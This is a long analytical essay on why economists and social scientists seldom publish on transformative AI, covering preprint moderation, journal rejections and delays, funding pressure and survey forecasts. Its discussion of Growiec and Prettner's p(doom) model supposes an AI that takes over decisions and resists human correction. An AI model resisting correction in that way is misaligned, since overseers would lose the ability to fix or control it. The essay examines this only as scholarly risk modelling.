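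The rule on position papers matters more. It covers only computer science, so a formal model like Restrepo's can still go straight into arXiv's economics section. But a political scientist's essay on AGI would often belong under "Computers and Society", which is part of computer science, and a moderator could ask which journal or conference had accepted it. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, authors returning from a one-year ban must also have each paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it.

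SocArXiv came closer to restricting the topic itself. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that during the pause it turned away papers about AI models and "theories about the future of AI", while considering empirical studies of AI in society case by case. The pause is over, and *AI Policy* (2026), which replaced it, doesn't exclude any of these subjects. But it tells moderators to watch for grand theories without support, "fanciful equations", implausible assumptions and claims that nobody can test. These criteria are aimed at machine-written junk and probably describe most of it, but a volunteer with five minutes to look at a paper would also see them in a fair amount of honest scenario analysis. An author who explains why each assumption is plausible should be safer, since untestable claims count against a paper only when they come "without justification". Moderators may also make exceptions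 for superficial theory papers that have passed peer review, or on appeal.

Avasthi complains that champions of open science have accidentally started building journals. That is unfair to moderators with thousands of papers to get through, but the problem is real for authors who turned to preprints because journals wouldn't take their subject. On part of arXiv, they now need a journal or conference to accept their paper before they can post it.

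### Pressure inside the movement

Forums also have gatekeepers, and some of them control funding. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticized research on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They argued that the field's most influential approach, which they called techno-utopian, builds contested moral values into seemingly neutral assessments of danger.

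The EA Forum post about the paper describes writing it as the most emotionally draining work either Cremer or Kemp had done. Senior scholars warned them privately that criticizing central figures in effective altruism could cost them funding from donors such as Open Philanthropy, and some tried to stop publication. More than twenty people reviewed the paper, which went through 28 versions, and Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute. Other members of the movement thanked them in private but didn't want to be named. People suspect the same preference falsification in political science departments, though here the hidden view was doubt about the movement.

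People on the donors' side replied quickly. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, apologized for what Cremer and Kemp had gone through and offered to fund more criticism of this kind. A grantmaker promised that the paper wouldn't count against them, and another commenter wrote that whoever had warned them hadn't spoken for Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp had said they didn't know whether the fears were justified. The scholars who warned them may have misjudged the donors, much as economists in Andre and Falk's survey misjudged their colleagues. But even a mistaken fear keeps people quiet, and a donor's public promise helps the next critic more than it helped Cremer and Kemp.

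Some readers blamed the paper. One found it poorly argued, with too many claims supported by only one or two citations, and complained that it didn't properly consider the case for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. The same reader thought that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that could do harm. Others objected strongly to this view, which is understandable because an author can't know in advance whether a donor will regard her criticism as bad or merely unwelcome, and the safest choice is to leave it out.

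The field has more sources of money than it had in 2021. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is still a very large funder. It has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which it also funds. Someone whose career depends on a few donors has fewer alternatives after a rejection than an economist, who can submit a rejected paper to another journal the same day.

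### What puts social scientists off

Even a social scientist who never needs the movement's money may not want to cite its work, partly because of the vocabulary. Forum writers use "takeoff" for a rapid rise in AI's abilities, "p(doom)" for the probability of catastrophe and "corrigibility" for an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. One of Growiec's referees, apparently unfamiliar with the last term, called it "correctability" in the report.

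Forum sources are also awkward to cite. An argument that is well known on LessWrong may exist only as an old pseudonymous post, and a referee who asks for the standard reference won't be happy with that. Forum writers can be just as careless about academic work. A commenter on Krueger's post complained that people were applying the study of complex systems to language models as though nobody had thought of it before. An economist might not read another forum post after finding one that rediscovered the elasticity of substitution without mentioning economics.

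Academics may also distrust a forum post because of the people and ideas associated with the forum. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics long regarded alignment researchers with the suspicion they would have of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". LessWrong also hosts posts about transhumanism and techno-eugenics, so a sociologist whose colleagues study racial bias in algorithms would hesitate to cite even a good post from the site.

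Research on this community gives such a sociologist more reason to hesitate. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treat AI safety as a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined its forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that these reinforce each other. In their example, a student reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, follows the forums, and takes a job at an AI company because of what she read there. She spends her evenings on safety papers from the same forums and never has to persuade anyone who started out unconvinced.

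The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power, which was hardly a neutral venue. The issue's introduction, quoted in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), argues that a small group of industrialists constrains what computer scientists can publish. And describing how people came to hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. Economics departments also recruit students, teach them shared assumptions and reward those who learn them well. But Ahmed and colleagues do explain why an outsider might discount agreement on the forums, since people who learned an argument from the same posts are not independent judges of it.

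A scholar can translate the vocabulary and find better references in a few days, but she can't control what the movement's donors do. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which drew on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, gave grants to many people and projects in this community. FTX went bankrupt later that year, leaving researchers who had accepted the money in good faith with FTX's name on their CVs.

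## Are these papers rejected more often, and how long do journals take?

Claims that journals shut out work on transformative AI rest mostly on anecdotes. The best documented is about Growiec and Prettner's (2025) *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose treatment by journals Growiec complained about on LessWrong. They ask how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for much faster growth. They put the paper on arXiv in March 2025 and presented it at conferences and seminars, where, by Growiec's account, audiences liked it and nobody seriously objected. By November, seven journals had rejected it without sending it to referees. One was *Futures*, a journal for interdisciplinary work on the future, whose editors replied that the results might be of interest but that the topic was outside the journal's scope.

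Another journal did send the paper to referees, then rejected it. Both referees complained that its probabilities had no factual basis. Growiec answered that the only way to measure the chance of extinction from AI would be to study past cases in which AI had wiped out humanity. He added, correctly, that the main result doesn't depend on any particular probability. The model calculates how much risk would be acceptable, and readers can compare that with their own estimate of the risk.

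One referee found the definitions of alignment and corrigibility too abstract and wanted to know how anyone would put them into practice. That is a hard question for two economists to answer, since AI researchers haven't settled it. Another objection in the reports was that it is too absolute to assume people could never take back control from an AI. Growiec replied with a joke about action heroes, but the criticism was fair, because the paper's results on dangers that build up slowly depend on nobody being able to intervene.

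These objections have little to do with hardness bias, since the paper is a formal model. It comes close to the case that Noy and Noy lacked, a model that referees rejected at least partly because of its premise. It is an imperfect example because the mathematics is fairly standard for growth theory, so some editors may have found it routine, and because Growiec gives a reason for only one of the seven desk rejections. Editors at economics journals thought the paper too much like futurism, but those at *Futures* may have thought it too close to economics.

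*Economic Modelling*, which isn't one of the top five economics journals, published the paper in 2026. Growiec lists it as article 107718 in volume 163. Growiec and Prettner released the replication files on 29 May, less than fifteen months after the arXiv version.

### What the paper does and how it changed

The model starts with a chain of events:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within some period, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the important decisions. p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. Even if they don't, they may go wrong later, and p₄ is the chance that the AI would then resist correction. If p₁ and p₂ were 100% and p₃ and p₄ were 10%, p(doom) would be 19%.

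Growiec and Prettner then ask whether the gamble is worth taking. If AI doesn't take over, consumption grows by 1.75% a year, as it has in the past. If a safe AI takes over, consumption grows by 30% a year in their main example, and they discount future welfare by 3% a year. A person's satisfaction depends on consumption, C, measured as a multiple of what she needs to stay alive:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

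θ measures aversion to risk. At θ = 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, without limit. At any higher θ, satisfaction has a ceiling. If W₀ is total welfare without the takeover and W₁ is total welfare with a safe AI in charge, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is 1 − W₀/W₁, assuming extinction would come immediately or not at all.

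| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42 years after takeover |
| 1.5 (baseline in 2026) | 0.28% | 196 years after takeover |
| 2 (baseline in 2025) | 0.001% | 379 years after takeover |

The answers are so far apart because satisfaction cannot exceed 2 when θ = 1.5. The published results imply that the model starts people at about 47,000 times subsistence, where they already have 99.5% of the maximum satisfaction. Explosive growth can add so little that even a small chance of extinction outweighs it. But 47,000 looks more like a year's consumption in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. If people started at 50 times subsistence instead, the acceptable risk of extinction would rise from 0.28% to about 9%.

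That criticism is more damaging than the ones Growiec reports, and a growth economist is well placed to make it. The referees criticized the probabilities, which hardly matter to the result, and seem to have overlooked the assumptions that produce it. Growiec and Prettner do warn that their findings are extremely sensitive to risk aversion.

Growiec and Prettner revised their manuscript after peer review. The new version, dated April 2026, uses a lower baseline for θ, which raises the acceptable risk about 240-fold. A new table matches the probabilities in the chain to the views of named people and groups, including Elon Musk, a panel of superforecasters and Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is very small. Growiec and Prettner calculate that even on LeCun's figures, and at θ = 1, society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to remove the risk. They also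 added a version of the model in which the yearly danger of extinction stops rising at a certain level, and a discussion of the model's limitations.

Some of this reads like a reply to people who found the probabilities subjective, though the referees at *Economic Modelling* may have asked for something else. The conclusion hardly changed. Growiec and Prettner still call the underinvestment in AI safety "colossal" and still think that a planner with realistic risk aversion would usually prefer not to build the technology. So the argument appeared in a journal without being toned down, after eight others had rejected it.

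### Papers that got through

Growiec's *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024) appeared in *Technological and Economic Development of Economy*, a journal published in Vilnius, eight months before he and Prettner posted their joint paper. It is mainly useful as evidence that he could find a journal for one paper on this danger while struggling to place the next.

Charles Jones of Stanford had more success with *The AI Dilemma*, a paper on whether faster growth is worth an existential risk, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. Growiec and Prettner build on it. The main difference is that Jones treats the danger as a single gamble, while they allow for an AI that turns harmful decades later. The premises are similar enough to make this a better comparison than most in this debate, and it suggests that the subject alone doesn't keep a paper out of a leading journal.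 But Jones is among the best-known growth theorists alive, and Growiec himself credits that reputation. We would need a similar paper by an unknown assistant professor to tell how much Jones's name mattered.

Jones's next paper on the subject is about how much to spend on reducing the risk, and it cites *The Economics of p(doom)*. It came out as an NBER working paper in 2025 and as a chapter in the NBER's volume on transformative AI. Because the chapter was invited, its publication is little evidence of how journals would have treated the paper.

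Growiec suspects that editors find human extinction too frightening to think about. He also suggests that they see nothing to gain from publishing a prediction of doom, because nobody would be left to admire them for being right. But the editors of the *American Economic Review*, a top-five journal, were willing to consider very large disasters. In 2015 they published Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck's "Averting Catastrophes", which Growiec and Prettner cite in another of their papers, *The Paradox of Doom*.

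A commenter on LessWrong told Growiec that they had got about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review after many rejections. They thought research on how to survive a nuclear winter was even harder to publish. If so, some of the resistance may be to research on catastrophes that haven't happened, rather than to research on AI.

Papers from around the time of Noy and Noy's list have had mixed success in reaching journals. Nordhaus's test for an approaching singularity was published in a good journal in 2021. A well-known paper on AI and growth by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones remains a chapter in the NBER's 2019 volume. Leopold Aschenbrenner circulated *Existential Risk and Growth* as a working paper in 2020, and Growiec and Prettner still cite it as a technical report, dated 2025 and with Philip Trammell as co-author. By contrast, Acemoglu's much more cautious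 *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* was a working paper in 2024 and an article in *Economic Policy* by 2025.

This looks like a bias toward modest forecasts, but there are too few cases to tell. Acemoglu is also more famous than Aschenbrenner, and some authors may never have submitted their working papers to a journal.

### What eight rejections can prove

Top-five journals accept about 6% of submissions. If every journal accepted 6% of papers and chose among them at random, an author would still have a 61% chance of collecting eight rejections in a row:

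(1 − 0.06)⁸ = 0.61

A paper submitted to eight journals that each accept 15% of submissions has a 27% chance of being rejected by all eight. Eight rejections are therefore common, including among economists who study minimum wages.

Seven desk rejections in a row are more unusual. If editors desk-reject half of what they receive, a typical paper would be desk-rejected seven times in a row about once in 128 times. If they desk-reject 70%, it would happen about 8% of the time. So Growiec and Prettner's experience is some evidence that editors dislike such papers, or at least that editors at the journals the pair chose do. But people hear about it because it was unusual enough to complain about, and an author whose paper was accepted by the second journal has no reason to write a post.

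A comparison group would help much more than more anecdotes. Researchers would have to identify every theory paper on transformative AI submitted to a set of journals and match each with another theory paper from the same pool and year, by authors with similar records. If the AI papers fared worse, the topic would be the likely reason.

Journal editors have data on rejections and review times but seldom share it. Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022), in *Publishing Economics*, asked the top five economics journals for the dates on which articles passed each stage of the publication process. Three agreed on condition of anonymity, and their records covered only papers they eventually published.

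Even with full access, a researcher would need roughly 750 AI papers and 750 comparable ones to have an 80% chance of detecting that journals accept 3% of the AI papers and 6% of the others. The top five journals have probably never received 750 papers on transformative AI. An experiment might be more practical. Researchers could send economists the same model, with the danger described as AI in one version and an engineered virus in the other, and ask whether they would recommend publication. Unlike a collection of rejection letters, this would test the premise while keeping the mathematics constant.

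### How long journals take

Publication times are much easier to measure, and they are long in economics. Hadavand and colleagues compared four of the top five economics journals and the *Review of Economics and Statistics* with leading journals in other fields. The times below are for articles published in 2012 and 2013. The acceptance rates are more recent, and the one for economics covers the top five.

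| Journals | Average time from submission to acceptance | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leading economics journals | More than two years | 6% |
| *American Political Science Review* and two psychology journals | Slightly over one year | 10% |
| *Nature* | Six months (average with *PNAS*) | 8% |
| *PNAS* | Six months (average with *Nature*) | 15% |

By 2020 the average time to acceptance in economics had risen slightly, even though authors now submit online. A typical economics paper took longer than 85% of the papers in the political science and psychology journals. The slowest paper in the earlier sample took seven years and five months to be accepted, longer than an assistant professor's probationary period.

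The figure for political science is an average of one political science journal and two psychology journals, so it's only a rough guide to the discipline. Sociology is missing because the *American Journal of Sociology* and the *American Sociological Review* didn't supply the data, despite several requests. Sociologists and political scientists who write books face different delays, which journal records don't capture.

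Authors cause much of the delay in economics. At the three journals that supplied full records, the average paper spent about ten months with editors and referees and twelve with its authors for revision. Among the slowest tenth of papers, authors took 26 months and journals took 18. Nearly a quarter of the articles went through four rounds. Hadavand and colleagues find that papers with more rounds receive somewhat more citations, but that among papers with the same number of rounds, those whose authors took longer receive fewer. They doubt that this is because weaker papers needed more work, but they can't rule it out.

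Journals handled theory papers about two and a half months faster than other papers and in fewer rounds. Hadavand and colleagues suggest this may be because a theory paper is clearly right or wrong when submitted, so the main question is whether its result is important enough. Since most economics papers on transformative AI are theoretical, those that journals seriously consider may move through review fairly quickly. But referees are most likely to disagree about a result's importance when the paper describes an economy that doesn't exist.

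Even accepted papers have to wait for an issue. The *Journal of Economic Literature* had accepted Hadavand and colleagues' study of slow publishing by June 2022 but didn't print it until 2024. This wait matters less than it used to, because a professor can list a paper on her CV as soon as a journal accepts it. But in Hadavand and colleagues' experience, universities heavily discount invitations to revise in tenure decisions, because many of those papers are never published in the journal.

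### What rejection does to a tenure clock

*The Price of Submission* (2026) follows a manuscript through a series of journals. It describes the rule that a manuscript can be submitted to only one journal at a time as rationing by time, because each rejection delays the next attempt by months. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) cites evidence that first response times at economics journals rose from about two months to between three and six.

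The cost to an author is easy to estimate. Suppose each submission has the same probability, p, of success, a rejection uses up r months, and the successful submission takes a months. An author will on average collect (1 − p)/p rejections before an acceptance, so:

expected time = a + r(1 − p)/p

Suppose the journal that accepts a paper takes 18 months (a), which is between the averages for economics and the other social sciences, and each rejection takes four months (r). An author with a 20% chance of acceptance at each journal can expect four rejections and a total wait of 18 + 4 × 4 = 34 months. With a 10% chance, the author can expect nine rejections and a wait of 18 + 4 × 9 = 54 months, which is three-quarters of a six-year tenure clock.

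| Chance at each journal | Expected wait if a rejection takes four months | Chance of acceptance within 72 months | Expected wait if a rejection takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34 months | 96% | 22 months |
| 10% | 54 months | 77% | 27 months |
| 6% | 81 months | 58% | 34 months |

If editors and referees are half as likely to accept a paper because it is about AGI, getting it accepted takes 20 months longer. The author's chance of not getting an acceptance before her tenure clock runs out rises from nearly zero to almost one in four. This assumes she starts the job with a finished paper. A tenured professor faces the same delay but does not risk losing her job over it.

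The last column helps to explain how Growiec and Prettner published so soon. If they began submitting when they posted the paper, their eight known rejections took about a month each. The paper went from arXiv to replication files in less time than an average accepted paper spends at a single leading economics journal. A quick desk rejection is discouraging, but an author loses far more time when a journal keeps a paper for half a year and then sends back a four-sentence report.

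The formula is pessimistic in some respects. Authors usually try the most selective journals first, so their chances improve as they go down the list. They also have several papers under review at once. But successive editors may reject a paper for the same reason. If nine editors in ten think the premise is absurd, revising the model won't help much, and the author has to find an editor who doesn't. Moving down the list also reduces the reward, since Heckman and Moktan found that top-five articles are especially valuable for tenure.

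Some journals have tried to speed up review. Since 2007, *Economic Inquiry* has let authors choose a fast track, on which it accepts or rejects a paper without asking for major changes. According to Hadavand and colleagues, the journal accepted 15.9% of fast-track papers and 14.9% of the rest. Nine in ten successful papers were accepted within seven and a half months on the fast track and within 17 months on the regular track. Authors five to ten years past their PhDs, many of them presumably facing a tenure or promotion decision, were over a third more likely to choose the fast track.

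This suits an author who needs a quick answer, but an editor who doubts the premise and might have asked for a stronger defense of it now has to reject the paper. Hadavand and colleagues also recommend that journals pass their referees' reports on to the next journal. That would save months for most papers, but a single hostile report could count against an unusual paper at one journal after another.

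### Results that age while they wait

*Generative AI at Work*, a study of call center workers, shows how much AI can advance between an experiment and its publication. The company in the study introduced an AI assistant built on a version of GPT-3, mostly in late 2020 and 2021. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond released the working paper in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the article in 2025, when companies were already selling models that could reason through long problems and operate software.

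The journal caused only about half of the delay. The researchers had already spent about two years obtaining the data, analyzing them and writing the working paper.

Academic papers on AI are often out of date for reasons unrelated to journals. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compares the models tested in more than 12,000 papers with the best ones available at about the time of testing. If the tests took place six months before publication, the typical paper used a model 10.45 points behind the leader on ECI, an index of capability. Assuming a full year reduces the gap to 3.83 points, so the typical model was behind even then. The gap was widest for papers on education, at 12.63 points. *Frontier Lag* warns against treating these figures as a measure of peer review, and mentions cost and access as plausible reasons for choosing an older model. Faster review would not solve the problem for a graduate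 student who can't afford the latest model.

Growiec uses this problem to argue for scenarios. He says economists will only begin to understand the effects of GPT-3 when everyone is using GPT-5. Theory holds up better. Restrepo's result about labor's share of income assumes that computers can do all the work, and a new model release doesn't make the algebra wrong. So the complaint that AI moves too fast for journals applies more to empirical research on existing systems, which journals supposedly prefer, than to speculative work. Scenario papers can still come out too late, since a study of how to tax an economy without wages is most useful before governments have to design the tax.

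### Submissions written with AI

Journals were struggling before language models could write a passable paper. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* cites figures showing that submissions to the top five journals rose from about 2,800 a year in the early 1990s to more than 5,800 in 2012. Research output in general has grown faster than the number of people available to check it. AI makes this worse because a paper now takes much less time to write, but an honest referee still needs a day or two to read it. ArXiv responded with its monthly cap.

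Average review times may not rise, because journals may desk-reject more papers instead. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a year and can find referees for 500, so its editors have to desk-reject half. If submissions increase to 1,500 and the number of willing referees stays the same, they have to desk-reject two thirds. A larger share of authors would then get a quick answer, and the journal's average decision time might fall. This would hurt authors whose papers can't be judged at a glance. An editor with forty papers to get through in a morning could easily mistake an AGI scenario by an unknown author for one of the thousands of grand theories that chatbots now produce.

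Submission fees are one way to discourage careless papers. *The Price of Submission* finds that 113 of the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept unsolicited papers charged a fee in July 2026. Of 66 journals that also appear in a 2019 list, 23 had raised their fees and only one had lowered them. Inflation probably explains some of the increases. Fees hurt graduate students more than well-funded professors. They also cost the most for authors who expect many rejections, as people who write about transformative AI say they do.

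AI could also save time. Authors account for more than half the delay at the top economics journals, and they spend much of that time rerunning analyses, checking proofs and answering referees point by point. Current AI systems are good at all three. If they cut a year of revisions to three months, that would save an author more time than any plausible speedup in refereeing.

Using AI as a referee is riskier for unusual work. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* tests language models as reviewers on more than a thousand economics papers. Such a system could check the derivations in a paper like Growiec and Prettner's within minutes, and might well have flagged that people start at 47,000 times subsistence. But if editors judge it by how well it predicts what good journals have accepted, it will learn those journals' tastes as well as their standards. A model trained that way would have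 few published papers about AGI to learn from, and might mark down a new one for being unlike the papers those journals usually accept.

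## Fear for reputation or honest doubt about AI?

Most social scientists have never sent a journal anything about transformative AI, so rejection records can't explain their silence. They may not believe the technology is coming, or they may believe it but worry about what colleagues would say. They may also take it seriously without seeing how to make a paper out of it. Each explanation predicts something different about what scholars think in private and who speaks up:

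| Reason for not writing | Private forecasts | Private views compared with public ones | Effect of tenure | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest doubt | Modest | The same | None | Stronger evidence about AI |
| Fear for reputation | Bold | Bolder | Tenured scholars speak more freely | Respected colleagues going first |
| No workable method | Serious but uncertain | The same | Little | A design that referees accept |

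One person can have all three motives, and someone who has avoided a subject for years may sincerely come to think it isn't worth studying. The motives still need different remedies, because an open letter from Nobel laureates might make a junior professor less afraid but won't give her a research design.

### What economists forecast in private

The best evidence on private views comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper that Philip Tetlock co-wrote. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the survey collected forecasts of the American economy in 2030 and 2050 from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists earned $100 an hour for about eight hours of work. The researchers knew who the respondents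 were, because they went back to people whose answers were inconsistent. But the paper quotes respondents without names, so a bold answer posed little risk to their reputations.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, calls the 69 "leading economists" in a blog post of the same title. This description is generous, since only two came from the pool of Nobel laureates and other well-known names, and 63% had never published in a top-five journal. About 3% of all the experts the researchers contacted finished the survey. Nearly all the economists study AI, growth or technology, which makes them a poor sample of the profession but a fairly good sample of the people who might write about transformative AI. The survey had no group of political scientists or sociologists.

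Respondents first estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI finishes years of research in days or months, no freelance programmer can outperform it, and robots can find their way around any home and do the dishes. The scenarios describe what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

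Respondents then forecast economic growth, first overall and then assuming rapid progress. These are each group's median forecasts of annual growth:

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

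The economists doubt AI's economic effects more than its technical progress. They think it more likely than not that AI will soon be able to do a week of programming, but expect economic growth to stay about where it is. Even if machines outperform people at most cognitive and physical work by 2030, the median economist expects growth in the late 2040s to be lower than it was between 1951 and 1973. Labor force participation would fall from 62% to 55%, with roughly half of the drop due to AI. These changes would be big, but far short of the 30% growth that Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention as a threshold for transformative AI. The economists' most common reason for their doubts was slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor also cite.

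This supports honest doubt as the explanation, and so do the other groups' answers. Superforecasters and people at AI companies don't face tenure review, yet their forecasts are only somewhat higher than the economists'. If fear for reputation were lowering the economists' forecasts, the gap should be much wider.

But honest doubt doesn't fully explain why economists write so little about transformative AI. An economist who believes that machines could outdo people at most work and add only a percentage point to growth holds a remarkable view, and could write a paper defending it.

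### How unsure they are, and about what

Karger and colleagues also divided the spread in the economists' forecasts of growth for 2025–2029 into four parts:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, for a given level of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, for a given level of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about how far AI will progress | 4.9% |
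| Disagreement between economists about how far AI will progress | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from economists' uncertainty about their own answers. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, the typical economist saw a one in ten chance that growth would be below 1% and the same chance that it would be above 7%. An economist this uncertain could easily take the subject seriously and still see no way to write a paper about it, as we would expect if the explanation about method is right.

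The split also contradicts Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI and growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Among these economists, disagreement about what AI would do to the economy accounts for about fifty times as much of the spread as disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

But this result partly follows from the low growth forecasts. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. They also expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so a 13-point gap in probability changes the growth forecast by 0.13 percentage points. If they had expected rapid progress to raise growth from 2.5% to 30%, the same gap would have changed the forecast by more than three and a half points. So Cunningham could be wrong about these economists but right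 about people who expect explosive growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include those with the most extreme beliefs. They also warn that two people who assumed "rapid progress" may have pictured different AI systems, in which case some of the apparent disagreement about economics is about AI.

### Could the survey have missed bolder views?

Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have anchored on the past, giving answers closer to the historical figures than they otherwise would have. The survey displayed past growth prominently beside the question, so anyone who expected growth of 15% had to type a number far above anything on the graph. A follow-up survey could measure this effect by showing the graph to only half of the respondents.

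The evidence on seniority is mixed. Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to experienced and North American economists, who were underrepresented in their sample. This lowered the forecast of growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress from 4% to 3.5%, and forecast labor force participation in 2050 from 58% to 55%. Senior economists may expect AI to have a smaller effect on growth than junior economists do, but a larger effect on work. Some of the difference may be due to region rather than seniority, and experience is only a rough guide to who has tenure.

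Several themes in the economists' written comments on rapid progress would surprise people in most economics seminars, including extinction and the collapse of society. We don't know whether these economists would say the same things to their colleagues, because the survey didn't record what they say to them.

### How a preference cascade works

When people misrepresent their views under social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, those in the majority may not realize that most others agree with them. Suppose all ten professors in a department privately think AI could transform the economy. The first will say so whatever anyone else does. The second will say so if one colleague already has, the third if two have, and so on up to the tenth. Once the first speaks, the other nine follow in turn, which is called a preference cascade.

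If the second professor instead needs two colleagues to speak first, nobody follows the first professor, and a visitor concludes that one member of the department is eccentric and the other nine are skeptics. Both departments hold the same private opinions about AI, so public statements alone are a poor guide to what economists believe.

Joel Becker wants to start such a cascade. Becker left academic economics and now works with Cunningham at METR. In *Economists, mobilize*, Becker argues that it is worth having colleagues think you're a crank, because the possible benefits are large and Becker expects the colleagues' own view to become untenable soon. The post compares talking to economists about AI with arriving at Heathrow in March 2020 in gloves and a mask while the family laughed.

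Becker borrows the main argument from Cunningham, who argues that AI has a more than 10% chance of outperforming people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years. Cunningham says this would be an unprecedented shock, so economists should treat it as urgently as the Second World War or Covid. Becker asks how many economists would disagree.

Karger and colleagues' survey suggests that many economists would object to the second step rather than the first. Economists in the survey gave, on average, a 14% chance (median 10%) to a scenario that is at least roughly as demanding, also includes physical work, and arrives by 2030. But they don't expect even that much progress to be an unprecedented shock.

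In a footnote, Becker claims to know tenured professors in top-ten departments who "privately agree". This is the most direct claim of preference falsification among economists, but it's hard to evaluate. Becker doesn't say how many, and people who discuss AI with METR staff are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. The professors also may not be hiding anything, since a tenured expert on auctions who thinks there is a 10% chance of an enormous shock has no particular reason to announce it.

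The usual account of fear doesn't fully explain why these professors would hide their views, because tenure should already protect them. If they are hiding their views, they must be worried about something tenure doesn't cover, such as their colleagues' respect or their students' chances on the job market. In that case, getting tenure wouldn't make junior scholars much bolder.

Becker also expects many economists to answer that they have little to contribute, and thinks they are very wrong. The post suggests randomized trials of AI in technical work, surveys that track workers' productivity over time, and models of how much AI speeds up AI research. Randomized trials are among the most respected designs in economics, so economists can't easily cite a lack of method as a reason to ignore at least that suggestion. But such trials measure existing systems. They could help show when AI research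 will start to speed up, but not what people would live on once machines did most of the work.

Researchers can also falsify their views by hiding skepticism. As transformative AI becomes a fashionable subject, an economist who thinks it is all hype may keep quiet around colleagues who have grants to study it.

### What an anonymous survey would need to ask

To detect preference falsification, a survey has to compare what people say in private with what they say when others can see it. The simplest way would be to ask economists the same questions about AI, after telling a random half that the researchers will publish their answers under their names. Everyone would have to agree to this possibility in advance, which would drive away those most afraid of being named, so the survey would probably understate the problem.

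A list experiment avoids asking anyone to admit to an embarrassing belief. Respondents see four harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. A random half also see a fifth, such as that AI will reshape society by 2050 at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. (Karger and colleagues' questionnaire offers almost this wording as one of three answers.) Then:

share who agree = average count with the fifth statement − average count without it

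If the averages are 2.5 and 2.1, about 40% of respondents agree with the fifth statement. If only 25% of a similar group agree when their names are attached to their answers, roughly 15% are hiding their view. If the counts have a standard deviation of about one, the method needs around 770 people in each half to estimate the true share to within ten percentage points. That is far more than 69, but Andre and Falk got almost 10,000 economists to answer a survey.

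The survey should also ask whether respondents have ever dropped a project on transformative AI, and why. Two hypothetical offers would help to separate the motives. Economists who would write the paper under a pseudonym may be held back by fear, and those who would write it if given a design that a good journal had already approved may be held back by a problem of method. People who would turn down both offers probably don't find the subject convincing or interesting. The survey should also ask respondents to guess what their own department thinks, because Andre and Falk's economists badly misjudged their colleagues' opinions about research. If most respondents are open to the subject but believe that others aren't, publishing that result might be enough to start Becker's cascade.

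### Careers of people who took the risk

Anton Korinek's career shows that an economist can take up AI early without being thought a crank. He first studied financial crises, then turned to the economics of AI in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports that he warned his future colleagues at the University of Virginia about the change before he joined them, and that they were supportive. There he also found a group of researchers from other fields who were studying AI. He is now a professor of economics, co-directs a university initiative on transformative AI, and heads research on the subject at Anthropic.

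Korinek's case shows that, years before this work became fashionable, a department could hire someone who openly planned to do it. But Korinek already had a record in an established field, while a doctoral student whose only paper is about AGI gives a hiring committee nothing else to judge. The story also comes from the university's own research news site, which is unlikely to report that colleagues were dismissive.

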